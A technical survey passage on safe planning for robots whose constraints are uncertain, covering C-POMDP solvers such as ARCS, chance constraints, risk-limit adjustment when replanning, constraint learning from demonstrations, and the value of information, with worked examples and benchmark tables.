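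The planner must also account for what happens beyond the end of the tree. ARCS computes how many steps the fallback can continue without exceeding the allowance. If the fallback costs at most 1 per step, the allowance is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the guarantee covers five steps, with a discounted cost of at most about 4.5. A sixth step could raise it to 5.3. The guarantee is unlimited if the fallback costs nothing, or if its highest cost per step divided by $1-\gamma$ fits the allowance. ARCS stops when the guarantee is unlimited at the end of every branch of the chosen plan and the upper and lower reward estimates at the start are close enough.

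If ARCS stops on its own, its policy is admissible and within the requested distance of the optimum. It may never stop, because its estimate of the fallback is conservative and some problems would require an infinitely deep search. If it runs out of time, it can return its best policy and the number of steps for which the cost limit is guaranteed to hold. A rover with a detour that every candidate rule allows has a fallback with no risk, so the guarantee covers any number of steps from the start of the search. The published version handles only one cost, so a designer with separate limits on energy and rule violations could not use it unchanged.

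### What the benchmarks measured

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with several C-POMDP solvers, including Walraven and Spaan's CGCP and a version of it that replans at every step with an updated belief and allowance. The test problems were the simplified cave, a larger cave called Tunnels, the Tiger problem (an agent can listen, at a penalty, before opening one of two doors) and RockSample (a rover examines rocks of unknown value). They gave each solver 300 seconds, except the replanning version, which got 300 seconds per action.

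| Problem | CGCP violation rate | CGCP reward | Replanning violation rate | Replanning reward | ARCS violation rate | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.12 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Tunnels | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Tiger | 0.75 | −1.69 | 0.14 | −2.98 | 0.00 | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 0.00 | 11.77 |
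| RockSample (7,8) | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 0.00 | 6.61 |

In Tunnels, the rover chooses among three routes. Tunnel A offers the most reward and is rocky with probability 0.8, tunnel B offers less and is rocky with probability 0.4, and tunnel C offers the least and is always clear. The limit on expected cost is 1. CGCP sends the rover through A in 51% of runs, even when the rover has observed rock there, and through B in the rest to keep the average cost within the limit. ARCS never uses A and chooses between B and C according to what the rover observes in B.

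The violation rate in the table is the share of runs in which the running allowance falls below zero, not a count of damaged wheels. In the simplified cave, CGCP exhausts the allowance whenever it enters A after a bad report, even when there is no rock there. ARCS has a violation rate of 0.00, but its average cost of 5.00 is close to CGCP's 5.19 (standard error 0.16), so the stricter rule produced no measurable reduction in damage in that problem. In Tunnels, the stricter rule did reduce damage, and the average cost fell from 1.01 to 0.44.

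ARCS is built to keep the allowance from going negative, so its zeros confirm that the software works but are not independent evidence of safety. The CGCP column is more informative because it shows how often a good C-POMDP policy offsets bad branches against good ones, which happened in between a third and three quarters of runs on these problems. Some high rates elsewhere in the results occur because the solver exceeded even the original cost limit. In Tunnels, for example, the solver CPBVI had a rate of 0.90 and an average cost of 1.62, against a limit of 1.

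Replanning usually reduced CGCP's violation rate without bringing it to zero, and in one RockSample problem the rate rose. Ho and colleagues ran the replanning version only 100 times per problem, compared with 1,000 for the others. Its apparent advantage in RockSample (7,8) is well within the error of about 1.5.

The results also show that ARCS scales poorly to large problems. In a RockSample problem with 247,809 states, both ARCS and CGCP simply drove to the exit. On RockSample (5,7), with the cost limit too high to have any effect, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 in 1,000 seconds, and CGCP reached 24.0. ARCS is slower because it stores a separate entry for each history, while CGCP can apply an improvement at one belief to many others. Adding $\theta$ to the hidden state makes each entry longer.

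Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their limits still apply to expected cost and suggest that limits on probability may suit some applications better. They don't test a probability limit in any of their benchmarks.

### Uncertain obstacles and two ways to cheat

*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) had already proposed a probability bound of this kind. The robot knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the obstacles' positions and shapes. The forbidden region is therefore fixed but unknown, and the obstacles' geometry corresponds to $\theta$.

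For a path fixed in advance, they draw a "shadow" around each obstacle, a region that contains the whole obstacle with at least a chosen probability. If the path touches no shadow, the probability of a collision is at most the sum of each obstacle's probability of extending outside its shadow. Passing the same obstacle again adds nothing to this bound, as with repeated crossings of one ledge. The algorithm enlarges each shadow until it meets the path, which gives the tightest bound of this form. In one test, a robot had to leave a box through one of two openings with a collision probability below 0.5%, and the algorithm certified that its path had a collision probability of at most 0.26%.

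A robot that observes and changes course needs a stricter definition than a bound on its average collision probability, because a policy can meet that bound by mixing a risky path with a safer one. Suppose the robot tosses a coin, then takes a path with a collision probability of $1.5\Delta$ on heads and $0.5\Delta$ on tails. The average is $\Delta$, but the path taken on heads exceeds the bound. A sensor report can have the same effect as the coin, as it does in the cave.

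A robot can also exceed its risk limit by replanning. In another example, it starts on a path with a collision probability of 0.3, most of which comes from the first obstacle. After passing that obstacle safely, it switches to a shorter, riskier path whose remaining collision probability is again 0.3. The future risk meets a limit of 0.3 at every belief, but the chance of a collision over the whole run is 0.51 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) because the robot never deducts the risk it has already taken.

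Axelrod and colleagues call a policy safe if its total collision probability stays within the bound under every possible sequence of observations. This "policy safety" rules out both tricks. It is hard to check, however, so they also define a stronger condition, absolute safety, which a robot can verify as it moves. Let $p_s$ be the collision risk at time $s$, given what the robot knows at that time. At every time $t$ the policy must satisfy

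$$\int_0^t p_s\,ds + \int_t^\infty \mathbb{E}[p_s\mid\pi]\,ds \;\le\; \Delta.$$

The first integral is the risk already taken, and the second is the risk remaining in the current plan. An RC-POMDP tracks its running allowance in the same way, with costs in place of collision probabilities.

Absolute safety implies policy safety, but the reverse can fail when a policy relies on information it does not have yet. For example, suppose a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop, is flying towards a wall with two gaps. One gap is blocked, with equal probability for each, and a sensor will identify it just before the drone has to choose. Waiting for the sensor has almost no risk, so this policy is safe under every sequence of observations. But any complete flight path chosen beforehand has a collision probability of 0.5, so the policy is not absolutely safe.

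An "information adversary" accounts for the difference. This imagined opponent sees the robot's observations, knows its policy and can cut off its information at any time. Axelrod and colleagues prove that a policy that stays safe against this opponent is also absolutely safe. By the same reasoning, a robot that plans to ask an operator which rooms are private needs a route that is acceptable without an answer, if the operator might not give one. The rover that scans before choosing a route already has this protection, because it can take the detour if the scanner fails.

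When a rule is unknown, later evidence can change the estimated risk of an action the agent has already taken. Suppose a rover crosses a ledge that is forbidden with probability 0.04, under a bound of 0.05, and a later scan raises that probability to 0.3. The rover has now broken the rule with probability 0.3, and it can't undo the crossing. If policy safety counted risk this way, the crossing would violate the bound even though it was acceptable when the rover made it. Absolute safety and the running allowance avoid this problem by recording each risk as the agent judged it at the time. The scan should change the estimated risk of future crossings but not the recorded risk of the earlier one.

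### Limits on the beliefs themselves

A designer can also place the limit directly on what the agent will believe. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman define $\phi(b)$ as the probability, under belief $b$, that the agent is safe at that moment. Their constraint has two settings:

$$\Pr\big(\phi(b_\ell)\ge\delta \text{ at every step } \ell\big)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

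The outer probability is over future observations. With $\delta=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of passing only through beliefs in which it is at least 95% likely to be safe. With $\epsilon=0$, it must be at least 95% likely to be safe in every future belief.

By choosing $\epsilon$, the designer decides how far to accept the argument about bad news. The rover with the free scanner could plan to take the direct route whatever the scanner reports. On the slope, it would be about 97% likely to be safe after a "lax" report and 31% likely after a "strict" one. The planner rejects this plan if $\epsilon=0$ but accepts it if $\epsilon=0.3$, because a "strict" report has a probability of only 0.26. With $\epsilon=0.3$, the constraint therefore sets no limit on how dangerous the slope may be after that report.

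The planner can often accept or reject a plan before it has simulated every sequence of observations. If it is set to sample 100 sequences with $\epsilon=0.1$, it can accept the plan once 90 have passed and reject it once 11 have failed. With $\epsilon=0$, it can reject the plan after one failure.

Since $\phi$ concerns a single moment, this constraint does not cap the probability of a violation over a whole run, which can be much higher if every step brings a fresh risk. Working with beliefs does, however, let $\phi$ measure things other than probability. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the rover, that could be the average number of degrees by which the slope exceeds its limit in the worst 5% of cases. Unlike a violation probability, this measure gives a ten-degree breach more weight than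 a half-degree one.

Their later paper, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, adds a check on the predicted belief, after the action and before the observation. A planner that samples only a few observations may miss those that lead to unsafe beliefs. The predicted probability of being safe is the average over all possible observations, so if it is below $\delta$, at least one observation must lead to a belief whose probability of being safe is below $\delta$, even if the planner never sampled that observation. Some beliefs can still be unsafe when the average is at or above $\delta$, so the planner must also check each sampled belief. When it finds an unsafe belief, it deletes the action that led there and removes that action's contribution from the value estimates higher up the tree.

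Like Ho and colleagues, Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise limits imposed only at the outset, because a robot that will apply the limit again when it replans is planning on behaviour it will not carry out. They also note that nobody has settled what the bound should be at each depth if a planner enforces a chance constraint from every belief. One answer is to subtract the risk already taken from the bound.

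### Carrying the limit forward

Both the complaint about replanning and a reply to it predate this work. In 1996 Moshe Haviv published an example with a fully visible state, where the share of time spent in bad states may not exceed 0.125 on average. With probability 0.5 the process enters a part of the system where that share is 0.2 and the agent has no choices. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, which earns 10 per step, and action $b$, which earns 20 per step with a bad share of 0.1. An agent planning from the start must reject $b$, because the average would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. An agent planning afresh at $y$ would accept $b$, because 0.1 is below 0.125. The shared limit therefore makes the agent more cautious at $y$ than a fresh plan would, whereas in the cave it makes the agent bolder after the news.

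Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, show that the contradiction disappears if the agent adjusts its limit correctly. The uncontrolled part uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125, which leaves 0.025. Since the agent reaches $y$ only half the time, its limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action $b$ exceeds that limit, so the agent chooses $a$, as it had planned. They prove that, under standard optimality conditions, the original policy remains optimal at every later state if the agent adjusts the limit this way.

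The same calculation works for the cave. The branch after a clear report uses 0.5 × 2 = 1 of the limit of 5. That leaves 4 for the branch after a bad report, so the limit there is 4/0.5 = 8. A rover that replans with a limit of 8 enters tunnel A, as its first plan required. RAO* makes the same adjustment when it passes risk limits down its tree. The replanning version of CGCP did not, so its low rewards are not evidence against adjusting the limit.

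Inconsistency is therefore a weak reason to prefer a bound at every belief, because a planner with enough memory can keep a bound at the outset and stay consistent. The disagreement is about whether the limit after a bad report should be 8 or 5. If it is 8, what the rover may do in a tunnel that is probably rocky depends on what it would have done in a tunnel that was probably clear. Chong and colleagues cite the mathematician Alexander Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen, and they call the concern legitimate.

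They give a lottery example in which the adjusted limit is plainly unreasonable. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and living prudently without a lottery win would keep this to 20%. If the chance of winning is 1%, the unused 10 percentage points from the other 99% of cases are all added to the limit for winning. That limit is then over 1,000% of the time, so it has no effect, and the optimal policy is to squander the prize. The limits that RAO* sets after unlikely observations can grow in the same way.

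Haviv proposed that every run should meet the limit, but in his example no policy could do that, because half of all runs end in the part where the share is 0.2. Chong and colleagues recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions. At $y$ the agent can't affect what happens in the other part of the system, so the limit should apply separately to the outcomes of $a$ and $b$, and the agent may then choose $b$.

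A bound at every belief can fail in the same way as Haviv's proposal. Suppose a rover is parked on a slope and has to come down. With probability 0.1, a reading will reveal that even the safest way down has a risk of 0.08. Otherwise, the safest way has a risk of 0.01. The lowest achievable risk overall is 0.017, which is below a bound of 0.05. But no policy meets that bound after the bad reading, so the problem has no solution if the bound applies at every belief, although no earlier mistake caused this. Following the advice of Chong and colleagues, the designer could instead limit how much risk the rover adds to the lowest achievable risk at each belief. With a margin of 0.03, the rover could accept a risk of up to 0.11 after the bad reading and 0.04 otherwise, and its total risk would be at most 0.047.

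## Obeying every plausible constraint, or replanning as constraints are revealed

A planner that bounds risk at the outset or at every belief has to work out in advance what it would do after each possible observation. For a robot in an unfamiliar building, this may be infeasible. In a maze experiment by Chou and colleagues, for example, the unknown constraint has 30 parameters and a single laser scan can contain 30,000 points. The third position avoids planning for each possible observation. The robot takes a route that satisfies every constraint consistent with its data. If no such route exists, it chooses the best fixed route under its current belief, sets off, and replans when it learns something.

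### The case for obeying every candidate

Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of constraint parameters consistent with the data. The configurations that all of them allow form the guaranteed-safe set:

$$\mathcal G = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal F}\{\kappa : g(\kappa,\theta)\le 0\}$$

A path inside $\mathcal G$ has zero probability of violating a constraint as long as $\mathcal F$ contains the true $\theta$. The designer needs no prior, so nobody has to defend a figure such as the 0.2 probability of the rover's strict slope limit. The path also meets any risk bound, at the outset and at every belief, and replanning inside $\mathcal G$ adds no risk. The path stays safe even if the sensors fail halfway.

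But each further candidate can only shrink $\mathcal G$. If exactly one of five ledges is forbidden and the rover doesn't know which, obeying every candidate rules out all five, although four are safe. A rover that has to cross one of them then has no plan. Chou, Ozay and Berenson kept their robots inside $\mathcal G$ in earlier work, but gave this up as a general method because $\mathcal G$ can be tiny or disconnected. In most realistic tasks, the robot therefore has to plan against its belief and replan.

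### What a demonstration reveals

Suppose a person walks from a door at (0, 0) to a door at (10, 0), with distances in metres, and the path bends at (4, 3) and (6, 3). Someone minimising distance would bend only to avoid an obstacle, so an obstacle must touch the path at both points. If the obstacle is a box aligned with the walls, its west side is at x = 4, its east side at x = 6 and its north side at y = 3. The path gives no information about the south side, which could be anywhere between y = 3 and the room's south wall at y = −5.

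Chou and colleagues make this inference with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any locally optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under standard assumptions. For a demonstrated path $\xi$ with cost $c$, the main ones are

$$\nabla c(\xi) + \sum_t \lambda_t \nabla g(\kappa_t,\theta) + (\text{terms for known constraints}) = 0, \qquad \lambda_t \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_t\, g(\kappa_t,\theta) = 0.$$

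The first condition requires that a constraint block each small change that would lower the cost. The last requires $\lambda_t$ to be zero except where the path touches the unknown constraint's boundary, so the unknown constraint can block changes only there. Known constraints can block changes too, so if a car's limited steering fully explains a bend in its path, the bend is not evidence of an obstacle.

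Solving these conditions for $\theta$ gives one constraint that explains the demonstration, but the robot needs every such constraint. The algorithm finds the largest box of parameter values that all satisfy the conditions, removes that box from the search, and repeats until no such values remain. If the obstacle is a union of boxes, the search finds every consistent value in finitely many rounds.

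For other shapes, the algorithm uses zonotopes, which generalise boxes by allowing slanted sides. In one two-dimensional example, which took 30 minutes, a simulated collision on the right of the map also removed the uncertainty on the left, because only some of the candidate shapes could explain the collision.

The belief over $\mathcal F$ is the rescaled prior, which discards some evidence because it treats every consistent value as an equally good explanation of the demonstration. If the south side of the box in the room were at 2, the straight line between the doors would be clear, and the person would probably have taken it. The KKT conditions still allow that value because they rule out only small improvements to the path. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes a method that can use such evidence. Assuming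 the reward is known, the method generates trajectories that would have earned more reward than the expert's and learns from them what the constraint may forbid.

### Choosing a route with boxes in parameter space

Given the belief, the robot looks for the fixed trajectory that minimizes its objective while being safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ serves as the risk bound $\Delta$. Suppose a robot in the same room has to pass between the box and the south wall, and its belief about the position of the box's south side is uniform from −5 to 3. A path along the line $y$ is safe if the south side lies north of it, which has probability $(3-y)/8$. The violation probability is 0.125 at $y=-4$ and 0.05 at $y=-4.6$. Going further south lengthens the path, so a robot with $\varepsilon=0.05$ passes at −4.6. No path satisfies every candidate constraint, because the box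 may reach the wall.

With more parameters, the set of $\theta$ for which a path is safe can have a shape that is too complicated to integrate over. Chou and colleagues have the planner choose a few boxes $B_1, B_2, \dots$ in parameter space together with the path. The boxes must lie inside $\mathcal F$ without overlapping, and the path must be safe for every $\theta$ in each of them. Under a uniform prior, the chance constraint becomes a condition on volume:

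$$\sum_i \mathrm{Vol}(B_i) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal F)$$

The boxes may leave out some parameter values for which the path is also safe, so the planner can overestimate the risk and take a longer route than necessary, but it can't underestimate the risk. If the dynamics or the constraint are too complicated for the optimisation, the planner instead draws a finite sample of constraints from the belief. It can then underestimate the risk, because the result depends on the sample.

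None of the experiments fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance. One version of the planner minimises $\varepsilon$, and the other minimises the trajectory's cost divided by its probability of being safe. If each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected total cost until one succeeds is $c/p$, so the ratio is a sensible guide for a robot that can try again. But it puts no limit on risk. A route that costs 10 and is safe with probability 0.8 has a ratio of 12.5, which is lower than that of a route that costs 14 and is certain to be safe. A route that costs 5 and is safe with probability 0.5 has a ratio of 10, so the planner would choose it over both.

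### Responding to information without planning for it

As the robot moves, it rules out parameter values that contradict its sensor readings and plans again. It switches to the new plan if the old one is now unsafe or too inefficient.

In some cases the robot can prepare its switches between plans before it sets off. If it abandons a plan only when it learns that the plan is unsafe, it needs contingencies only for the points where the plan enters uncertain ground. One of the paper's illustrations has two such points, but the robot needs only one contingency, for the case where the first point is blocked, because any box consistent with the data that blocks the second point also blocks the first.

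A plan with contingencies resembles a branching policy, but the planner chooses the first route without considering the contingencies and adds them afterwards. The rover with the unknown slope limit would lose reward this way. Adding a scan before a fixed route lowers its reward by 1 without any benefit, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ the rover would take the detour for a reward of 4 and miss the plan that scans first, which is worth 7.44.

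If the scanner runs automatically and the rover gives up nothing to use it, replanning earns as much on average as a branching planner could. A "lax" report lowers the risk of the direct route to 0.027, the replanning rover switches to that route, and the average reward is 8.44. Replanning therefore does worse than branching only when the agent has to give something up for the information, such as time, reward or a more convenient route.

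In the maze experiment, the planner partly makes up for this by requiring the robot to have a clear view of any possibly unsafe point before reaching it, and to be able to brake in time. This ensures that the robot gets the information it needs to avoid a collision, but the planner still doesn't count what the robot might learn along a route as a reason to choose it.

### The three main experiments

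Chou and colleagues compared their policy with an optimistic planner in each experiment and with one other method. The optimistic planners treat uncertain space as free and replan when it turns out not to be.

| Experiment | Measure | Belief and replanning | Other method | Optimistic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with payload | Violations per run | 0.54 ± 0.94 | 1.30 ± 1.36 (obeys sampled constraints) | 9.10 ± 4.65 |
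| Arm beside a shelf | Path cost (rad) | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations or box model) | 143.31 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Control cost | 1.28 ± 0.27 | 6.29 (obeys every plausible constraint) | 5.51 ± 1.65 |

In the first experiment, a quadrotor carries a payload of unknown weight around an obstacle of uncertain size. The weight is modeled as an unknown limit on control effort. One demonstration reaches an effort of 97.85 without hitting the limit, so the limit lies between 97.85 and 100. The quadrotor has only 30 time steps, too few to reach the goal while obeying every candidate constraint. It first tries to climb over all the possible obstacles, which may exceed the effort limit. If its torque sensor detects a violation, it switches to a route around the obstacle.

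The sampled-constraint method draws candidate constraints from the same belief and obeys all of them, adding more until no plan satisfies them all. It more than doubled the number of violations. Under a fixed time limit, choosing which constraints to satisfy evidently works better than obeying whichever ones the sampler draws.

An average of 0.54 violations is still high by the standards of a chance constraint. The first plan satisfies 69.1% of the constraints in the belief, so its violation probability is about 0.31. The contingencies after one, two, three and four violations satisfy 54.9%, 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0% of the constraints still possible at that point. The chance of a second violation is therefore 0.31 × 0.45, or about 0.14, and the chances of a third and a fourth are about 0.06 and 0.02. The expected total is 0.53 violations, close to the measured average. The distribution of violations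 also matched the theory closely over 500,000 trials. The planner therefore computes its risk correctly when the true constraint is a random draw from the belief, as it was in these trials. But a designer with a risk bound of 0.05 would have had to reject the flight or allow more time.

The maze is a better case for replanning. Five demonstrations reveal five obstacles but little about their size, and the quadrotor has a laser sensor with a range of two metres. The replanning quadrotor plans a path through a region that one obstacle might cover, with contingencies in case the passage is partly or completely blocked. The planner that obeys every candidate constraint avoids all such regions, and its plan has almost five times the cost. It is no safer, because the braking requirement already prevents the replanning quadrotor from colliding. When a robot can detect a violation before it happens,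 a wrong guess about the constraint only forces a detour. In the payload experiment, the quadrotor had no such warning and learned about the obstacle and the effort limit by violating them.

### When no candidate fits the evidence

The seven-joint arm has to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations partly reveal the shelf, which the robot models as one box with six parameters. The arm has no camera in this task. When a joint exceeds its torque limit, that shows only that the arm has touched something somewhere beyond that joint.

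The arm swung wide of the shelf and hit a box on the lower shelf that was not in its model. The contact showed that at least one of 300 sample points on the end effector was inside an obstacle, and that the space the arm had already moved through was clear. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the clear space and the contact together, so every value of $\theta$ had a likelihood of zero and Bayes' theorem could not produce a new belief. The method then added a second box, which raised the number of parameters from 6 to 12, computed a new belief and planned a path further out that reached the goal.

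This check works because the likelihoods are exactly zero or constant. With a noisy sensor, the least bad candidate would keep some probability and, after rescaling, might look convincing. The check also can't detect a wrong model that fits the observations. If the hidden box had stood directly against the shelf, a slightly larger shelf could have explained the contact, and the arm would have kept planning with one box. The arm detected the error by colliding, so the predicted violation probability of its first path was wrong.

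The path costs favour the belief-based policy by a wide margin, but they come from a single task. The version without demonstrations also lacked the box model, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. That version had to bump into the shelf several times to locate it. The optimistic planner ignored that neighbouring movements tend to be blocked together, so it tried them one after another. Another run used imperfect demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The arm again hit the hidden box, revised its model and reached the goal, with a cost of 7.78.

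Computation time is a serious limit in this setting. Updating the belief with a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the robot knows whether each point is safe. Updating it with a contact measurement that had 300 candidate points took up to 30 minutes, because the robot has to consider which of them were in contact.

### Constraints without a known shape

The box model suits shelves, but a tree would need a great many boxes. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, replace the parameters with a Gaussian process over the constraint function $g$ itself. The method has four steps:

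1. For each moment of a demonstration, it checks whether the path could be optimal there without the unknown constraint. If it could not, the path must be touching the boundary, so $g$ is zero at that point.
2. It works out which way the boundary faces, and keeps the point only if the KKT conditions allow a single direction.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the zeros and directions. The result is an estimate of $g$ everywhere, with an uncertainty that grows away from the data.
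4. It grows a tree of possible movements from the start, and adds a movement only if the whole path to that point is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The last step uses the joint probability for all points on the path. Errors at neighbouring points are usually correlated, as they are for repeated crossings of one ledge, and a Gaussian process gives these correlations directly.

The table shows the percentage of states each model misclassified, first those wrongly classified as safe, then those wrongly classified as unsafe. The version with a margin classifies a point as safe only if the estimate is at least two standard deviations inside the boundary, which corresponds to a probability of about 98%.

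| Constraint | Gaussian process | With margin | Fitted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 |
| Hills above a height limit | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
| Two boxes | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Tree | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| Obstacle for a three-link arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

The boxes were exact only when the method knew in advance that there were two. A neural network trained on the same data wrongly classified between 11% and 53% of states as safe. The column with the margin also shows how overcautious it can be to obey every plausible constraint. On the hills, the margin removed nearly all the dangerous errors but unnecessarily closed off almost two thirds of the map. Chou and colleagues see some benefit in this caution, because it keeps the robot near places where the demonstrator has been,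 but they also list it among the method's limitations.

The planner itself uses joint probabilities and no such margin. With a required safety probability of 0.9, it produced five plans for the hills and six for the tree, and all eleven respected the true constraint. If each plan independently had a 10% chance of failing, all eleven would still succeed about 31% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for the stated probability.

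Margins are still in use. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) presents a method that learns constraints on the positions of tracked points from visual demonstrations and tightens them before planning. The tests include a robot arm, a deformable rope and tasks that people demonstrated.

### Asking for the most informative demonstrations

These methods all learn from whatever demonstrations they are given. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where each new demonstration starts and ends. Their algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the existing demonstrations and draws several plausible constraints from it. It finds the point on each constraint's boundary where the process is most uncertain, then picks a start and a goal such that the shortest route between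 them should touch the obstacle at that point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, the start and goal lie on either side of the bulge. If it curves inwards, they lie along the line perpendicular to the boundary. Because the direction of the curve is unknown, the algorithm requests a demonstration for each case.

In the earlier room example, this would mean asking the person to walk between two points close to the south side of the box. A path that bent around the two south corners would identify the last unknown side.

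For three constraints on a wheeled robot, active requests left 0.04%, 0% and 0.44% of sampled points misclassified, against 2.12%, 0.88% and 5.08% with randomly chosen starts and goals. For a quadcopter, the error was 0.81% against 5.77%. The advantage was smallest for a point robot and a rectangular obstacle, at 2.38% against 3.08%, probably because a Gaussian process tends to produce smooth boundaries and fits sharp corners poorly wherever the demonstrations are. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on hardware, but give no error rates because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

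These figures measure the map's accuracy, not the robot's later behaviour. An error of 0.8% is harmless if it lies where no route goes, but it can cause a violation on every run if it lies in the only doorway. The paper doesn't report how often plans based on the learned constraints broke the true ones. In simulation, the demonstrator was an optimisation program that always returned a locally optimal path. A person might stay well away from the obstacle, so their path wouldn't touch the boundary at the point in question.

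### Learning before the task and learning during it

Asking for demonstrations in advance moves the risk to someone who already knows the constraint. The robot can learn a limit precisely without going near it, which is valuable if its only other way to detect the limit is a bump sensor. In the room, one more demonstration could locate the south side of the box exactly. A robot that passed along $y=-4$ without contact would learn only that the side lies north of −4, which removes an eighth of the range. The robot can also reuse what it learns from demonstrations in later tasks, while a robot that learns constraints as it goes must take risks to gather evidence during the task.

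Learning constraints from demonstrations takes the demonstrator's time, and it takes more when the designer assumes less about the constraint. The main experiments with box models used one, two and five demonstrations, while the Gaussian-process experiments used between 4 and 50. Some of these demonstrations may be wasted, because the active learner selects its requests by uncertainty about the boundary, without reference to any task. It could request demonstrations near the south side of the box even if every later task took the robot north. A planner on the augmented state could treat a request as another information-gathering action, and would make it only if the answer might change the route enough to justify the demonstrator's time.

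Evidence gathered during the task is about the route the robot is actually taking, and it can reveal constraints that the demonstrations missed. Neither of the arm's two demonstrations revealed the box on the lower shelf, and the arm found it only by hitting it.

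## When learning about the constraint lowers the violation probability

A robot that learns where the forbidden region lies can stay further away from it or pass closer to it, depending on what its planner optimises. If the planner minimises risk, a free observation provably never raises the violation probability on average. But a planner that maximises reward within a risk bound can take more risk after the same observation.

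### The least achievable risk

Let $m(b)$ be the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from belief $b$:

$$m(b)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{x,\theta} b(x,\theta)\,\Pr(\text{violation}\mid x,\theta,\pi)$$

The minimum is outside the sum because the agent has to choose one policy without knowing $\theta$. For any fixed policy, the sum is an average weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The minimum of a set of linear functions is concave, so its value at an average of beliefs is at least the average of its values at those beliefs.

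Now suppose the agent receives an observation before it acts, at no risk and with no change to its physical state. Observation $o$ arrives with probability $p_o$ and leads to belief $b_o$. Under Bayes' theorem the possible new beliefs average back to the old one, $\sum_o p_o b_o = b$, so concavity gives

$$\sum_o p_o\, m(b_o)\;\le\; m(b).$$

The left side is the least risk with the observation, and the right side is the least risk without it. The inequality holds because the agent could always ignore what it observed.

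The argument comes from the theory of the value of information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces that theory to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments and to DeGroot, who generalised Shannon's entropy to arbitrary losses. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the generalised entropy is $m(b)$. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) gives the corresponding result for rewards, where the best expected payoff is convex in the belief, so the value of free information is at least zero.

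The inequality holds on average, but a single observation can raise the minimum risk. For the rover parked on a slope, it rose from 0.017 to 0.08 after an unfavorable reading.

To find when the average falls strictly, take a policy $\pi^*$ that is safest before the observation. The reduction in risk is

$$m(b)-\sum_o p_o\,m(b_o)=\sum_o p_o\big[er(b_o,\pi^*)-m(b_o)\big],$$

and no term in the sum is negative. The reduction is zero exactly when $\pi^*$ is still a safest policy after every possible observation. To lower the least risk, some observation has to change what the safest course of action is. If the agent has an action that is safe under every $\theta$ it considers possible, $m(b)$ is already zero and no observation can lower it. The rover with the detour is in this position.

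Actions that are certain to be safe may be less common than they look. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) points out that many statistical models put some probability on arbitrarily large errors, which makes it infeasible to require zero probability of failure. In a simulation in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, some of the robot's position samples were already unsafe, and the planner rejected every action, even staying put. When the planner removed the unsafe samples before predicting the next step, as the execution-risk recursion does, staying put counted as safe.

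### Two corridors

A robot has to pass through one of two corridors. Exactly one is forbidden, and it is the left one with probability 0.3. Without a sensor, the robot goes left and violates the constraint with probability 0.3. A sensor that indicates which corridor is forbidden may lower this probability, depending on its accuracy.

| Sensor accuracy | Probability that left is forbidden after a "left" report | Safest choice after that report | Least violation probability |
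|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | – | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.39 | left | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.56 | right | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.79 | right | 0.10 |

With the 90% sensor, the robot takes the corridor that the sensor does not report as forbidden, so it breaks the rule only when the sensor is wrong. With the 60% sensor, a "left" report raises the probability that left is forbidden from 0.30 to 0.39, but left is still safer than right. A "right" report lowers the probability that left is forbidden. The robot therefore goes left in every run, and its risk stays at 0.30. A single reading can lower the risk here only if it is more than 70% accurate. If the left corridor were forbidden with probability 0.05, the sensor would have to be more than 95% accurate.

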